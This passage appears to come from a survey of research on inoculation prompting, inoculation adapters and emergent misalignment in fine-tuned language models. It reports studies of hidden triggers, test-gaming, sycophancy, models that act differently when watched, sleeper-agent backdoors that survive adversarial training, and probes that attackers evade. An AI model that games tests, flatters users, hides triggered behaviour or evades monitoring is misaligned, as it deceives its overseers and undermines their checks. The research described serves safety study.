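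In their simplest test, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English, but still often in capitals. When the data mixed French and Spanish answers and only the Spanish ones carried the instruction, the model learned to answer in French.

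The "malicious, evil" instruction also greatly reduced emergent misalignment from datasets of insecure code, test-gaming and unpopular tastes, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues added a secret trigger to the examples of insecure code but not to an equal number of secure ones. An instruction that mentioned "an unusual token" kept the trigger from working, although it did not name the trigger.

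The instruction must describe the trait. An instruction that mentioned writing code but no flaws gave no protection. To test whether the instruction's meaning mattered, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. The effect was weaker in a parallel test with a character called Alice, who writes in capitals.

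Wichers and colleagues used smaller open models and checked whether they still learned the useful part of the data.

| Task | Unwanted habit in the data | Result of asking for it in training |
|---|---|---|
| Python problems | Code that passes only the visible test | More correct solutions and less test-gaming than ordinary fine-tuning |
| Restaurant reviews | Higher ratings whenever a review mentions ambiance | The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut |
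| Greatest common divisors | Praise for users, who are always right | Most instructions that called the user correct reduced agreement with wrong answers, often at a small cost in accuracy |
| Replies on Reddit | Abusive but persuasive replies | Four of five instructions lowered harassment scores |

Every training answer to the Python problems was a cheat, but with two of the four instructions, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. It could still learn correct syntax and how to follow a request from those answers. The review task is a standard test of a spurious feature, with the correlation reversed in the test data. The developer removes the shortcut by stating it in the prompt, without collecting examples where the shortcut fails.

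Small changes in wording could matter a great deal. On the divisor task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that most strongly brings out the habit before training. Across four experiments, how strongly an instruction did this correlated with how well it worked, with coefficients from 0.57 to 0.90. The rule failed in a fifth experiment, because the model was not trained to follow instructions and none of the candidates brought out the habit.

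The developer must also know about the unwanted habit beforehand. Preliminary results suggest that the protection weakens with longer training, and two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested became more willing to misbehave on request. Both papers cover only fine-tuning on example answers. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic later reported that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in a reinforcement learning setup close to the company's production training.

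### Surprising triggers

In the two-number model, fine-tuning leaves $b=-3$ and $c=6$. The trait is now rarer by default but depends more strongly on the instruction. A later prompt similar enough to the instruction to count as $s=0.6$ would bring out the trait 65% of the time.

Real models behave similarly. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt describing only the kind of code the model writes could still bring out broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues got misaligned answers from their inoculated models with prompts as harmless as "You are a direct, honest assistant". The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

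Their most extreme case mixed 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all written in a distinctive format, with 3,000 ordinary ones. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers to questions that used that format. When the training prompts included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", nine of ten models almost never did so when tested without an instruction. With the instruction added back at test time, the rate was close to 100%. Testing with "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also led the models to call themselves Hitler in a substantial share of answers. The results varied widely between training runs, and after training with a different instruction, the trait appeared only when the prompt was very similar to that instruction.

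Two more familiar remedies also left hidden triggers. The first is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. When 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was harmless chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when a prompt asked it to format its answer as Python. When 20% was recipes for poisonous fish dishes, the model responded normally to a user bored on a road trip but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip. The second remedy is further training on good examples. After 10,000 examples, the rate with the Python prompt fell to 0.41%, still ten times the rate without that prompt.

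These models had learned a spurious feature. The fish and the Python format marked the bad examples in training, and these cues later triggered bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. A standard safety test without such a cue will miss the problem, and a developer who does not know which examples were bad is unlikely to guess the cue.

Production training may be less prone to this. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's cut the rate at which the original instruction brought out misalignment from 21.6% to 11.6%, and similar instructions no longer brought it out. In another experiment, adding written reasoning to the training examples cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Training on the same answers with the reasoning removed still cut it to 6.3%, so most of the drop cannot come from the reasoning text itself.

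### Inoculation adapters

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, move the request for the unwanted trait from the prompt into the model's weights. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. They first train one adapter, $A$, on examples of the unwanted trait alone. They then freeze $A$ and train a second adapter, $T$, on the task data, which contain both wanted and unwanted traits. If $W$ stands for the original weights, the model uses

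$$W+A+T\;\text{ in training}\qquad\text{and}\qquad W+T\;\text{ in use.}$$

Because $A$ already produces the unwanted trait, training puts little pressure on $T$ to learn it. During training the trait depended on $A$ and not on any text, so no prompt should be able to restore it once $A$ is removed.

The method also works for traits that a prompt cannot bring out. In one test, the training answers were in French and in a cipher that the model did not know, and the developers wanted it to learn only the French. Inoculation prompting failed because a prompt asking for an unknown cipher has no effect. The adapters let the model learn French without reliably learning the cipher. In six set-ups, training $A$ on examples from an unrelated source worked about as well as training it on examples that matched the task.

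Across nine set-ups, the basic adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits but preserved less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting did. Two variants with learned gates that vary the adapter's strength kept more of the wanted traits but suppressed the unwanted ones less. On average, the adapters as a group did better than inoculation prompting, but the confidence intervals are too wide to say by how much.

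Riché and colleagues searched for surprising triggers in three set-ups. Inoculation prompting left many, including prompts that negated the training instruction. They found none that the basic adapter had added. One gated variant had a few weak triggers and the other had several clear ones, so removing $A$ does not guarantee that a model will have no surprising triggers. An automated search through 20 conversations with each model also found no new triggers for the basic adapter or the gated variant with weak triggers, a result the researchers call weak evidence.

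### Is robustness research safety research?

Those who count robustness as safety research argue that most accidents are failures of generalisation. Developers test systems before release, so a system that later does harm has usually behaved well in the tests. They also point out that reward models, monitors and the language models that grade safety tests all judge systems whose training may reward getting past them. The flattery calculation shows what happens when such a judge is accurate only on average.

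Critics reply that more capable models fix much of this, and they have good evidence for natural shifts. Miller and colleagues found that models with higher ordinary accuracy usually do better on shifted data too, and in 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks have a strong positive correlation with general capability. A capable language model has also learned a great deal about what people want, and could infer that the coin is the goal in a game that has one.

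But the trend does not extend to adversarial attacks. A model may also know what people want and not act on it, if training rewards something else. Experiments on emergent misalignment by Dubiński and colleagues offer a small test of the critics' claim, because several of them used both GPT-4o and its more capable successor, GPT-4.1. With 20% insecure code and the Python prompt, the more capable model gave misaligned answers 31.2% of the time, against 22.3% for GPT-4o, though two models from one company cannot establish a trend. Capability can also make a wrong goal more harmful. Langosco and colleagues argue that an incompetent agent can cause only accidents, while a competent one with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach much worse outcomes. Research that improves competence under shift without changing the goal could therefore reduce safety.

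A second objection is that the standard benchmarks, such as images whose pixels have changed by eight brightness levels, are far from the catastrophes that people fear. That is a fair criticism, and a higher score on CIFAR-10 is not in itself a safety result. But the methods apply beyond the benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-Red and regret-based training in mazes both solve versions of the min–max problem that researchers first worked out on small images. Adaptive attacks came from the same research.

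The hardest objection concerns a model that behaves well when it is watched and badly when it is not. According to the objection, such a model has recognised the shift and chosen its response rather than misread an unfamiliar input, so understanding the situation better would make it more dangerous. Part of the answer is that a difference in behaviour does not prove a choice. The model that misbehaved on fishing trips had picked up a cue from its training data, and a cue that marks a test could work in the same way. If so, methods that break the link between cue and behaviour would help.

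Adversarial training may not help if a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being trained, because the method needs examples of the bad behaviour and such a model will not produce them. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, and found that adversarial training could teach the models to recognise the trigger more precisely without removing the behaviour. Developers therefore also look for evidence inside the model, for instance with activation probes. Probes are themselves learned classifiers, and attackers can adapt to them, as they did to the probes for Gemini.
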